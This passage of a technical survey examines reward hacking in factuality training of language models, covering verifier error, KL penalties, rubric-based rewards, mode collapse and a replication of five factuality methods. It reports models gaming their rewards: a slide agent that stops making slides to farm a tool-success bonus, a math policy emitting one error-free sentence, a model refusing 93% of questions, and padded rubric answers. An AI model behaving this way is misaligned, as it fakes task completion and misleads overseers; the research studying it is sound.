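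| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the score | A company publishes pages that support false claims about its product, and the verifier retrieves them |

Manheim and Garrabrant classify the "cobra effect" as adversarial. In the story, which they treat as doubtful, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect the money. A policy behaves similarly when it deliberately gives wrong answers to earn credit for stating zero confidence in them.

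Any inexact score produces the regressional effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this effect is also the easiest to correct, because Bayes' theorem shows how much to discount a high score. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply once optimisation leaves the familiar range.

### How much of a high score is truth

Suppose a response's score is its truthfulness plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that in this case reduces to

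expected truth = score · Var(truth) / ( Var(truth) + Var(error) )

A response that scores 3 therefore has an expected truth of 3 · ½ = 1.5. The verifier is unbiased because its errors average zero over all responses, but they average 1.5 among responses that score 3, since a favourable error helps a response reach that score. Halving the variance of the error raises the expected truth to 2 for the same score.

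In this model, a higher score always means a higher expected truth. Selecting harder for high scores therefore keeps improving the answers, but their expected truth rises only half as fast as their scores.

This reassuring result depends on how the error is distributed. The next table compares normal error with an error whose probability density is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)². Both have mean 0 and variance 1, but the second is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Truth is normally distributed in both cases.

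| Score | Expected truth, normal error | Expected truth, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

With heavy-tailed error, the expected truth rises at first as the score increases, then falls back towards zero, the average for all responses. A truth of 10 is so improbable under the normal distribution that a score of 10 almost always comes from one very large error. Selecting roughly the top one in 5,000 responses means taking those that score above 5 with normal error, or above 10 with heavy-tailed error. The selected responses have an average truth of about 2.7 with normal error and 0.3 with heavy-tailed error.

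*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds the same contrast. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of the law, but if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. The result depends on how thick the error's tail is relative to the goal's. If the two had the same heavy-tailed distribution, the goal would still make up half of any score on average, by symmetry.

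### Why a KL penalty does not fix heavy tails

The KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy close to the starting model, does not reliably prevent this. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true quality of the starting model's responses is light-tailed, such policies are no better than the starting model.

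A policy can raise its average score with little KL divergence from the starting model by producing an extreme score very rarely. Suppose the starting model scores above t with probability 1/t³, so it scores above 1,000 once in a billion responses. A new policy raises that chance to one in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by at least about 1, but its KL divergence is only 0.013. Raising the probability of a score above a million to one in a million adds at least as much to the average, with a divergence of about 0.00003. A larger weight β on the divergence doesn't solve the problem, because the policy can aim for a more extreme score and make the divergence smaller again. With normally distributed scores, by contrast, raising the average by one standard deviation requires a divergence of at least 0.5.

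The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. It also requires rewards with no upper limit, so this particular failure can't occur with factual precision, 0/1 correctness or the Brier score, which are all bounded. A bound does little to prevent ordinary reward hacking, though. If a reward lies between 0 and 1, raising its average by 0.1 requires a divergence of at least 0.02, but with β = 0.001 the penalty for that minimum divergence is only 0.00002.

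Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. For one, they scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model and found that the rewards were approximately normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and raise average reward by less than 0.03. They found no sign of catastrophic errors, though they could not search every possible sequence.

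Light-tailed error doesn't guarantee improvement either, because the error may depend on a response's true quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a score is exact for very good and very bad responses but has a normal error with variance 4 for middling ones. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores come almost entirely from middling responses with large positive errors, and the gain from selection disappears. A verifier that is erratic only on half-true answers would have this flaw.

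### The rise and fall of a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimisation pressure in 2022, when developers mostly trained language models on learned models of human preferences. Human judgements were too expensive for the experiment, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

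The proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The change in the gold score fits

best of n samples: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

Here α reflects the early gain and β the rate at which it erodes, so this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. (Gao and colleagues note that the second formula probably fails very close to the start.)

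Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on the training settings.

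Later work revised the explanation for the fall in the gold score more than it revised the curve itself. Gao and colleagues had already pointed out that the regressional effect alone cannot cause this fall. Kwa and colleagues proved that independent, light-tailed errors would not cause it either. Since the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, they suggest that the errors depend on quality, so responses that exploit the proxy also tend to be worse.

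### Errors that do no harm

Not every error in a reward is harmful. Shang and colleagues classify reward errors by how they affect policy-gradient training, which includes GRPO.

- **Usually harmless:** an error on a response that still scores below the policy's initial average. If that average is 0.6 and the verifier gives an invented biography 0.3 instead of 0, training still makes the biography less likely.
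- **Harmless for a time:** an error on a response that the starting policy almost never produces. The longer the training, the rarer the response has to be for their proof to apply.
- **Helpful:** too low a reward for a mediocre response that the policy produces more often than the best one. This avoids the delay that partial credit can cause.
- **Harmful:** a higher reward for a false answer than for the right one. A middling reward for a common false answer can cause the same delay, even if the right one earns more.

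The proofs assume exact gradients, a single prompt and rewards between −1 and 1. That reward range excludes the unlimited errors in Kwa and colleagues' theorem. The proofs explain how training with a noisy verifier can improve a model for a while, but they do not rule out failure in a long run where a rare exploit becomes common.

Shang and colleagues studied partial credit by training Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two extra instructions. When one instruction was much easier at the start, a reward of 0.5 for following each one could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding the model only for following both could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, either reward tended to work. In some cases, partial credit taught both instructions quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the starting difficulty does not settle which reward to use.

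They also used the classification to predict which of 13 reward models would train four language models best. The usual test counts how often a reward model prefers the worse response. Ignoring mistakes where the worse response scored below the policy's average usually improved the predictions, but their correlation with training results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on a fixed test is therefore poor evidence that a reward will work well in training.

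### When the verifier follows an incomplete rubric

A reward can fail because the verifier makes mistakes, which a better verifier can correct. It can also fail because the specification leaves something out, and even a verifier that applies the specification correctly cannot penalise faults it never mentions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward as a compression of many qualities into one score, so very different responses can earn the same score.

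Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, such as "names the most common side effects", and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that a verifier marks as met. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. Some runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored the same responses with the same rubrics, so any difference in score came from the verifier.

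A verifier error that is uncommon overall can account for most of the new credit a policy earns during training. Mahmoud and colleagues found that only 10.3% of the weak verifier's judgements on the original model's medical responses wrongly gave credit. They also calculated, among criteria the verifier had newly credited since the last checkpoint, the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science.

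Training with the weak verifier also produced the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had found. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score was still rising when training ended. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical weak-verifier run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the share of wrongly credited criteria grew by a similar amount.

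To test for gaps in the rubric itself, the panel of judges compared the original model with the one trained in medicine under the strong verifier. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

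Part of the reason is that criteria requiring something to be present carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. During training, the share of "presence" criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses also grew longer and contained more false claims. Factual precision has the opposite problem, because it penalises unsupported claims but not omissions.

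A stronger verifier reduced the overall loss of quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine (1.02 elsewhere in the paper) and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each setting, and they found only a correlation between the rubrics' emphasis and the decline. They also compared the panel of judges with human experts on individual criteria, which doesn't establish that people would share the judges' overall preferences.

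### Using several verifiers

A designer can also combine several verifiers into an ensemble. In the earlier calculation, averaging four verifiers with independent errors cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.25 and raises the expected truth of a response that scores 3 from 1.5 to 2.4. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected truth is only 1.8, and no number of verifiers can raise it above 2. An uncertainty penalty subtracts some of the disagreement between verifiers from their average, but it cannot detect a mistake they all make and may penalise obscure true claims. Viswanathan and colleagues' results favour using uncertainty, since rewards clustered by one model's uncertainty were often much better than raw ones. But Mahmoud and colleagues' weak and strong verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, such as accepting one part of a two-part criterion,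 so an ensemble's errors may well be correlated. The three judges on their panel also favoured the trained model when they used the rubrics, so adding judges would not have fixed the rubrics. This evidence is indirect, because neither group trained a policy on an ensemble of separate verifiers.

### Requiring each sentence to be necessary and correct

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) proposed FORK, a remedy for incomplete rubrics. FORK keeps the rubric score as a measure of recall and adds a precision score for everything the response contains.

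1. Split the response into units of about one sentence.
2. Match each rubric criterion to the units that help to meet it, and divide one point of credit equally among them.
3. Add up each unit's credit, and call the unit necessary if the total reaches a threshold that a grading model sets for the response.
4. Have the grading model judge separately whether each unit is factually correct.
5. Compute precision P as the share of units that are both necessary and correct.
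6. Combine P with the rubric score R as (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R), where a β above 1 gives more weight to the rubric.

Suppose a rubric asks for Noether's birthplace, her birth year, her best-known theorem and her move to the United States. An answer has four sentences. The first gives her birthplace and birth year, the second repeats the birthplace, the third describes the theorem but wrongly dates it to 1935, and the fourth is about algebra in general. The answer meets three of the four criteria, so an ordinary rubric reward gives it 0.75.

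The sentences receive credits of 1.5, 0.5, 1 and 0. With a threshold of 0.75, the first and third are necessary, but only the first is also correct, so precision is 0.25. With β = 1, the reward is 0.38. Deleting the second and fourth sentences raises the reward to 0.60, and then correcting the date raises it to 0.86. The ordinary rubric reward would stay at 0.75 after both changes.

Ryu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as Mahmoud and colleagues did. The table shows results on the medical test set, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The win rate is against the original model, judged without the rubric.

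| Reward | Rubric recall | Precision | Win rate | Length relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rubric score | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Rubric with two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| Rubric updated during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 3.6 |
| Grading model's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 |
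| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

Adding criteria for necessary and correct content hardly helped, probably because two criteria carry little weight beside a long list of things to include. Recall was 3.2 points lower with FORK than with the ordinary rubric score, but precision was more than twice as high. With β = 1.25, recall returned to 35.8% and precision was 49.0%. On HealthBench, the win rate rose from 7.1% with the ordinary score to 74.1% with FORK.

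FORK's results also depended on how it measures and combines the two scores. Asking the grading model directly whether each unit was necessary, instead of dividing credit, lowered the win rate to 44.0%. Replacing the formula in step 6 with a simple average lowered recall to 26.2%, because the policy could make up for poor coverage with high precision. However, rewarding the grading model's overall preference produced nearly the same win rate as FORK, so FORK's clearest advantage over that simpler reward is its better coverage.

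The results for truthfulness are more modest. On a seven-point scale for factual correctness, the judge gave the original model 4.90, the model trained on the ordinary rubric score 3.77, and the FORK model 4.81. FORK therefore prevented most of the drop but did not make the model more accurate than it was before training.

FORK also depends on a grading model that can make mistakes. In a test on 40 responses, the grader's judgements of necessity correlated at only 0.53 with those of three stronger models, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness. Because necessity depends on the rubric, a true and useful sentence that the rubric does not cover counts against the response. A policy trained for long enough could learn to leave such sentences out.

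## Loss of variety in a model's answers

Training on a reward can narrow the range of a model's answers even if the verifier makes no mistakes. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *The Choice of Divergence* that a trained model commonly solves more problems than it did before training when it gets one attempt at each, but often fewer when it gets many.

Mode collapse can mean three things. The model may give the same answer to a prompt every time. It may use one template for its answers to all prompts. Or its answers may stay correct and vary in wording but lose some of the styles and details they used to include, so that every biography of Noether covers her theorem in physics but leaves out her work on rings.

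When a question has only one right answer, a model should put all its probability on that answer, such as 1882 for Noether's birth year. Variety is worth keeping when a request has many good answers, or when something like a proof checker can pick out the good attempts. Variety also matters during training, because a GRPO group of identical answers produces no gradient.

### Why a single answer can earn the maximum

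Without a KL or entropy term, nothing in the objective requires variety. Let M be the highest reward that any response to a prompt can earn. For every policy,

E[r] = Σ π(y) · r(y) ≤ M · Σ π(y) = M

A policy that always writes one response with reward M reaches this limit, so it is optimal. If only one response earns M, this is the only optimal policy, because putting probability on any other response lowers the average. If several responses earn M, any mixture of them is also optimal. Ma and colleagues state that any optimal policy puts all probability on one response, but this is true only when a single response earns M.

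Binary rewards give many answers the same score, but continuous rewards rarely do. If two accurate biographies score 0.95 and 0.96, a model that maximizes the reward will never write the first, even if the difference comes from one verdict on an obscure claim.

Equal rewards don't guarantee variety either, because training may drift towards one of the equally rewarded answers. Suppose a policy gives one right answer with probability 0.30, another with probability 0.10, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Both right answers have an advantage of 0.6. In Shang and colleagues' simplified policy, their raw scores grow at rates of 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the gap between them widens. If the wrong answers count as a single response, the odds favouring the more common right answer over the other rise from 3 to 1 at the start to 8 to 1 when accuracy reaches 90% and 24 to 1 at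 99%.

### Does a KL penalty prevent collapse?

With a KL penalty of weight β, the objective has a unique optimal policy, which gives each response its starting probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Every response keeps some probability under this formula, but it can be so small that the model almost never produces that response. The policy can therefore still lose much of its variety, although *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the nonzero probabilities that it cannot collapse.

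*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual objective favours collapse even with perfect optimisation and unlimited computing power. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two responses more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, even if the starting model gave them equal probability. If two responses earn equal rewards, their relative odds stay the same, so a correct answer that the starting model rarely gave remains rare. *SAGE* (2026) attributes the neglect of unusual but correct reasoning to the same mechanism, in which the starting model's probabilities are multiplied by a factor that depends on reward.

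When two responses differ in both reward and starting probability, which one the trained model favors depends on β. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, a response with reward 0.75 starts out 6.7 times as likely as one with reward 1. Training makes the two equally likely at a β of about 0.13. At 0.15 the lower-reward response is still 1.3 times as likely as the other, at 0.10 the higher-reward response is 1.8 times as likely, and at 0.01 the lower-reward response has practically disappeared. Both responses therefore survive only if β is not too far below 0.10.

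Dymetman's analysis of binary rewards amounts to a partial reply to GX-Chen and colleagues. It uses the same formula as theirs but a different standard of variety. They call an optimum varied only if every high-scoring response has a high probability, while Dymetman requires only that the right answers keep their original proportions, as they do under a binary reward. His standard suits someone who wants to remove false statements and leave everything else alone, but is less suitable for someone searching for unusual proofs. His defence applies only to answers with equal rewards, so it doesn't cover a graded score that gives one answer 0.95 and another 0.96.

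Dymetman attributes the collapse of real models to limits on what the network can represent. His example uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. His policy chooses the last token from the middle one alone, so it cannot represent the ideal optimum. At β = 0.2 it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it puts 97% on 000 alone. Under the ideal optimum, the six valid sequences other than 000, 111 and 222 have about 49% of the probability. He also reports that a policy able to represent the ideal still collapsed at small β when he trained it by exact gradient steps. Collapse may therefore depend less on the optimum than on the path training takes, as in the drift from 3:1 to 24:1.

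*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead attribute the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence. Training with the usual penalty minimises the reverse divergence KL(π ‖ p), where p is the optimum. This heavily penalises responses that are very unlikely under p but tolerates leaving out some that are likely. The forward divergence KL(p ‖ π) penalises such omissions. GX-Chen and colleagues object that a sufficiently flexible model can match p under either divergence, so the direction matters less than the shape of p.

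Another, weaker remedy is to reverse the penalty so that it measures KL(π₀ ‖ π) from the starting model π₀. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a limit on how much variety this preserves. If the best strategy starts with 10% of the probability and earns 0.1 more reward than any other, then at β = 0.001 the optimum gives it at least 99.1%. The other strategies keep less than 1% in total, though this is far more than they would keep under the usual penalty.

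### A slide-making agent that stopped making slides

In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to research a topic and build a slide presentation by calling 14 tools. Six scores measured the quality of the slides. After each tool call, the agent's reward was the change in overall quality, plus 0.01 if the call succeeded or minus 0.02 if it failed. Training used GRPO with groups of two and no KL penalty.

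At step 200, the agent scored 0.724 for quality, compared with 0.544 before training, and it completed 46 of 48 test presentations. At step 300, it scored 0. It made two useful calls and then called a slide-review tool on its other 33 turns. By step 1,000, it called this tool on all 35 turns and produced no slides. The tool always reports success, so each call earned a reward of 0.01, or 0.35 for the whole episode.

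The proof about single-response optima does not explain this collapse, because the agent didn't settle on the behaviour with the highest reward. Changes in quality add up to the final quality, so a presentation scoring 0.724 would have received about twice the reward. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam point out that calling the review tool carried no risk, whereas a call that might improve the slides could also fail. Using groups of two made this worse, because when the two rewards differ, the advantages are always 1 and −1, regardless of the size of the difference.

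Overlap with the agent's research results made up 5% of the quality score, but nothing checked whether the slides were true, so this was not a test of a factuality reward. It does suggest checking factuality rewards for any response that earns a reward without any risk of failing, such as "I don't know" under Binary RAR.

### One sentence with no mistakes in it

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME competition problems, using only scores from models that check reasoning step by step. One of these checking models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, looks for the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest score given to any step. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The trained model answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

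That sentence contains no error, and when the reward is a minimum, further steps could lower the score but not raise it. Binary RAR has the same property, but smoothed precision would give the sentence 0 because it makes no claims.

This run is only partly comparable to factuality training, because the reward checked mathematical steps and the policy could solve almost none of the problems, so training had few good answers to reinforce. Tiwari and colleagues do not report a KL weight, so the run doesn't show whether a KL penalty would have prevented the collapse.

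The form of the reward influenced how much the policy wrote. With a second step-checker, which estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, the policy wrote elaborate but wrong reasoning instead of almost nothing. Its reward rose above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. On new problems, rewording the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics removed 43% of the gain in reward, so style accounted for much of the gain.

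### Seeing a collapse early

A designer can track several measures during training, and each one misses something.

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability across answers, and its exponential can be read as an effective number of answers. In the earlier example of majority voting on Noether's birth year, two updates cut this number from 2.5 to 1.6, although all three answers were still possible. Ma and colleagues saw a related sign of lost variety in ordinary GRPO training, where the variance of the model's confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Entropy also falls when a model learns the right answer, so a designer has to compare entropy with accuracy on held-out questions.

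Counting distinct answers per prompt is easy for dates and names. For long answers, the designer first has to group responses that make the same claims, because small changes in wording can hide a loss of variety in content. The count also misses a template that answers to different prompts share. Comparing the openings and structure of answers to unrelated prompts would have revealed both of the collapses above.

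Success in k tries, usually written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k samples is right. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly, and after training it always answers four of them correctly and the other six incorrectly. Success in one try rises from 30% to 40%, while success in eight tries falls from 94% to 40%. The measure is less useful for facts that are easy to guess. For example, a model that picks a birth month at random has a 75% chance of finding the right one within 16 tries.

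The spread of rewards within a group falls when the responses become alike, but also when the model gets a prompt right every time. Under a graded reward, an inconsistent verifier can keep the spread up even when all the responses make the same claims. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam at first took a wide spread of rewards at step 300 as a sign of healthy variety, but tests showed that it came from leftover behaviour of the original model and that the agent had already stopped producing usable presentations. Designers should track the spread of the raw rewards, not of GRPO's normalised advantages.

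### Remedies and what they cost

Raising the KL weight, β, is the simplest remedy. Dymetman derives how large β can be for a 0/1 reward. If half the starting model's answers are right, the optimal model is right 90% of the time at β = 0.45 and 99% of the time at β = 0.22. With a graded reward and β = 0.1, a response scoring 0.95 keeps 61% of its starting odds relative to a perfect one, while a response scoring 0.5 keeps under 1%. In theory, then, weights far above the usual 0.001 to 0.04 need not reduce accuracy much.

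The trade-off between variety and accuracy is harder for real networks. In Dymetman's three-token example, the policy that best covered the valid sequences was right only 39% of the time, only slightly better than the starting model's 35%, while the collapsed policy was almost always right. Chen and colleagues raised β, which stopped the very short answers produced under Binary RAR, but they did not measure variety. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam recommend a KL penalty for longer runs but did not test one.

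Kruszewski and colleagues let the designer trade accuracy against variety by setting a parameter α. Their target p is the starting model with its wrong answers removed, and the reward for a sampled response is (p/π)^(1−α) − 1, with large values capped. The table shows the reward before the cap for a right answer whose target probability is 10%.

| Response | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
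| Right, but the policy gives it only 1% of the time | 9.0 | 2.2 | 0.02 |
| Right, and the policy gives it 40% of the time | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.01 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1 | −1 |

When α is near 1, this is almost an ordinary 0/1 reward, while α = 0 strongly favours right answers that have become too rare. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs that the proof assistant Lean can check. Low values of α gave the best success in 256 tries of any method they compared, and high values gave the best success in one try. GRPO with a β of 0.1, a bonus for less likely proofs and direct training on pass@k lay along the same trade-off curve. None of these methods increased variety without lowering success in one try. Across the models they plotted, success in 256 tries ranged only from roughly 82% to 88%, while success in one try ranged from about 55% to 72%.

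*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also suggests that keeping variety can reduce accuracy. On mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the usual KL penalty worked better than the reversed one, probably because the reversed one kept entropy higher than was useful.

An entropy term rewards the model for spreading probability across responses, without reference to the starting model. A KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus, along with a term that favours responses that are likely under the starting model. GX-Chen and colleagues note that an entropy term alone has the same problem with unequal rewards, because a reward gap of 0.1 still changes the odds exponentially. An entropy term can also reduce accuracy. If there are a million wrong responses for every right one, the optimal model under a 0/1 reward is right only half the time once the term's weight reaches 0.07. For whole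 paragraphs, the ratio of wrong responses to right ones is far higher.

Diversity rewards have the clearest measured drawback. Hwang and Hwang's bonus for rare answers lowered single-sample accuracy by almost 12 percentage points. Those runs had no true labels, so the drop in accuracy may be different when a verifier separates right answers from wrong ones.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the policy's probability of that outcome. The probability then cancels out of the gradient, leaving Σ r(y) · ∇log π(y), and the optimum gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. With a 0/1 reward, all correct answers become equally likely. If the reward were factual precision, an answer with half its claims unsupported would be half as likely as a fully supported one, which is far too lenient.

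GX-Chen and colleagues instead add a small amount to the reward of good responses that the starting model found unlikely:

β · ( log π₀(z) − log π₀(y) )

Here y is any response that scores above a threshold, and z is the most likely such response in the batch. Every response above the threshold gets the same base reward as z, so they are all equally likely under the new optimum. The paper reports gains in both quality and diversity for language models and for models that design molecules. The risk with a factuality reward is that if the verifier mistakenly accepts a false answer, the starting model's low probability for that answer would no longer count against it. The amounts added to the base reward are also tiny, about 0.014 for a response a million times less likely than z at β = 0.001, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would enlarge them in a group where every response scores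 above the threshold.

Early stopping worked for the slide-making agent, whose best version came from step 200. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam suggest stopping when the reward levels off, but in their own run that would have been too late. The average training reward kept rising between steps 200 and 350 and levelled off only around step 400, at least 100 steps after quality had reached zero. A stopping rule therefore needs a measure of quality that is separate from the reward. Stopping early also gives up any gains from further training. In a shorter run on three example presentations, quality was still improving, from 0.623 at step 100 to 0.689 at step 200.

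## Testing whether training made the model more truthful

A rising reward does not prove that a model has become more truthful, and published tests may not prove it either, because groups that propose factuality rewards usually choose their own starting model, questions, judge and score. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reran five training methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* and then compared them on the same model and questions. None fully reproduced its published results, and none clearly beat the untrained model on the shared tests.

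### Five methods, rerun

- FLAME uses DPO on prepared pairs of responses, ranked by factual precision.
- FactAlign labels prepared responses, and single sentences within them, as desirable or undesirable. A response is desirable if its F1@100 beats the model's own average.
- KnowRL uses GRPO and adds scores for format, facts and a short answer, with a refusal worth more than a wrong answer.
- FactGRPO uses GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. It rewards smoothed precision plus a bonus for relevance.
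- FAITH, which Dong and colleagues published in 2026, samples the model repeatedly to estimate whether it knows an answer. It adds the estimate to the prompt and trains with proximal policy optimization on a reward that depends on it.

FactGRPO is Amatya and colleagues' name for the method that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. (Binary RAR comes from a different group, whose lead author is also called Chen.) The replication's first run left out the relevance term. A second run, which the shared tests use, restored it with the original main model's reward weights, 0 for detail and 0.1 for relevance. The second run's reward therefore matches the original, but it ran for 400 steps instead of about 3,700 and trained a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, instead of the whole model.

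The table compares published results with those Amatya and colleagues obtained in each method's own setup.

| Method | Result | Published | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | FActScore gain over ordinary DPO, biographies | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME | AlpacaEval win rate against ordinary DPO | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | Change in F1@100, retrained model | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL | SimpleQA score, released model | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
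| FactGRPO | Precision, biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH | Average precision gain from reinforcement learning | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Several of these gaps can be explained by differences in setup. FLAME's reward models were never released and its judge is no longer available, so Amatya and colleagues used substitutes. Their FactAlign run omitted the general-purpose data used in the original, and the released FactAlign model did beat its starting model by 2.7 points. Their FactGRPO run had about a tenth of the original training and gained 1.1 points on biographies, compared with 21.2 in the original. With so much less training, it neither confirms nor refutes the original result.

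KnowRL's score reproduced, but it is misleading because it leaves out refusals. The released model refused 93.0% of 500 questions, compared with 10.2% before training, and the number of right answers fell from nine to two. The score still rose, because two out of 35 attempts is a higher share than nine out of 449.

The reward favours refusing whenever the model's chance p of answering correctly is below two-thirds, because a refusal earns 1 and an answer earns an average of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 from the answer term. Four of Amatya and colleagues' KnowRL runs ended with refusal rates of 97% to 100%. A fifth, which began with supervised training and used the paper's lower learning rate, had a refusal rate of 0.2%.

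### The same model and the same questions

For the shared comparison, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method. They tested long answers on 495 biographies and 253 fact-seeking instructions, and short answers on 1,000 SimpleQA and 817 TruthfulQA questions. They scored the long answers with VeriScore, first without and then with a relevance filter, in which a language model judges whether each claim addresses the prompt. With the filter, a claim counts towards precision only if it is supported and relevant.

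| Model | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision with filter | F1@20 with filter | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 | 17.0% |

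Only two of the gains in the table are statistically significant. FAITH's higher filtered precision comes from answers averaging three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in filtered F1 depends on K, the number of supported claims an answer needs for a full recall score. Amatya and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in an earlier pool of answers. Adding FactGRPO's new answers to the pool raises K to 23, and the gain is no longer significant.

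When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article, FactGRPO's precision was significantly higher than the untrained model's, whereas it had been slightly lower when they used web search results. Switching to Wikipedia also cut precision by about 20 points for every model that wrote long answers, so the source of evidence affected precision more than the training method did.

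The comparison is better evidence about the supervised training that precedes reinforcement learning than about the rewards. FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA had already dropped to 23.6% after the supervised stage. In the four methods with a separate supervised stage, the next stage changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 percentage points. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, with adapters and mostly with smaller training budgets than the originals. Their results show that published gains are fragile, but not that longer training with the same rewards would fail.

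### Rewards for format, brevity and filler

Amatya and colleagues also scored every model's answers with every method's reward. FLAME's reward gave the untrained model's answers a higher score than those of the model trained with FLAME. FactGRPO's reward gave the highest scores to its own model's answers, but only because the other models' answers lacked the required tags and earned −1. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards depend on length, format or brevity instead of the factuality that the tests measure.

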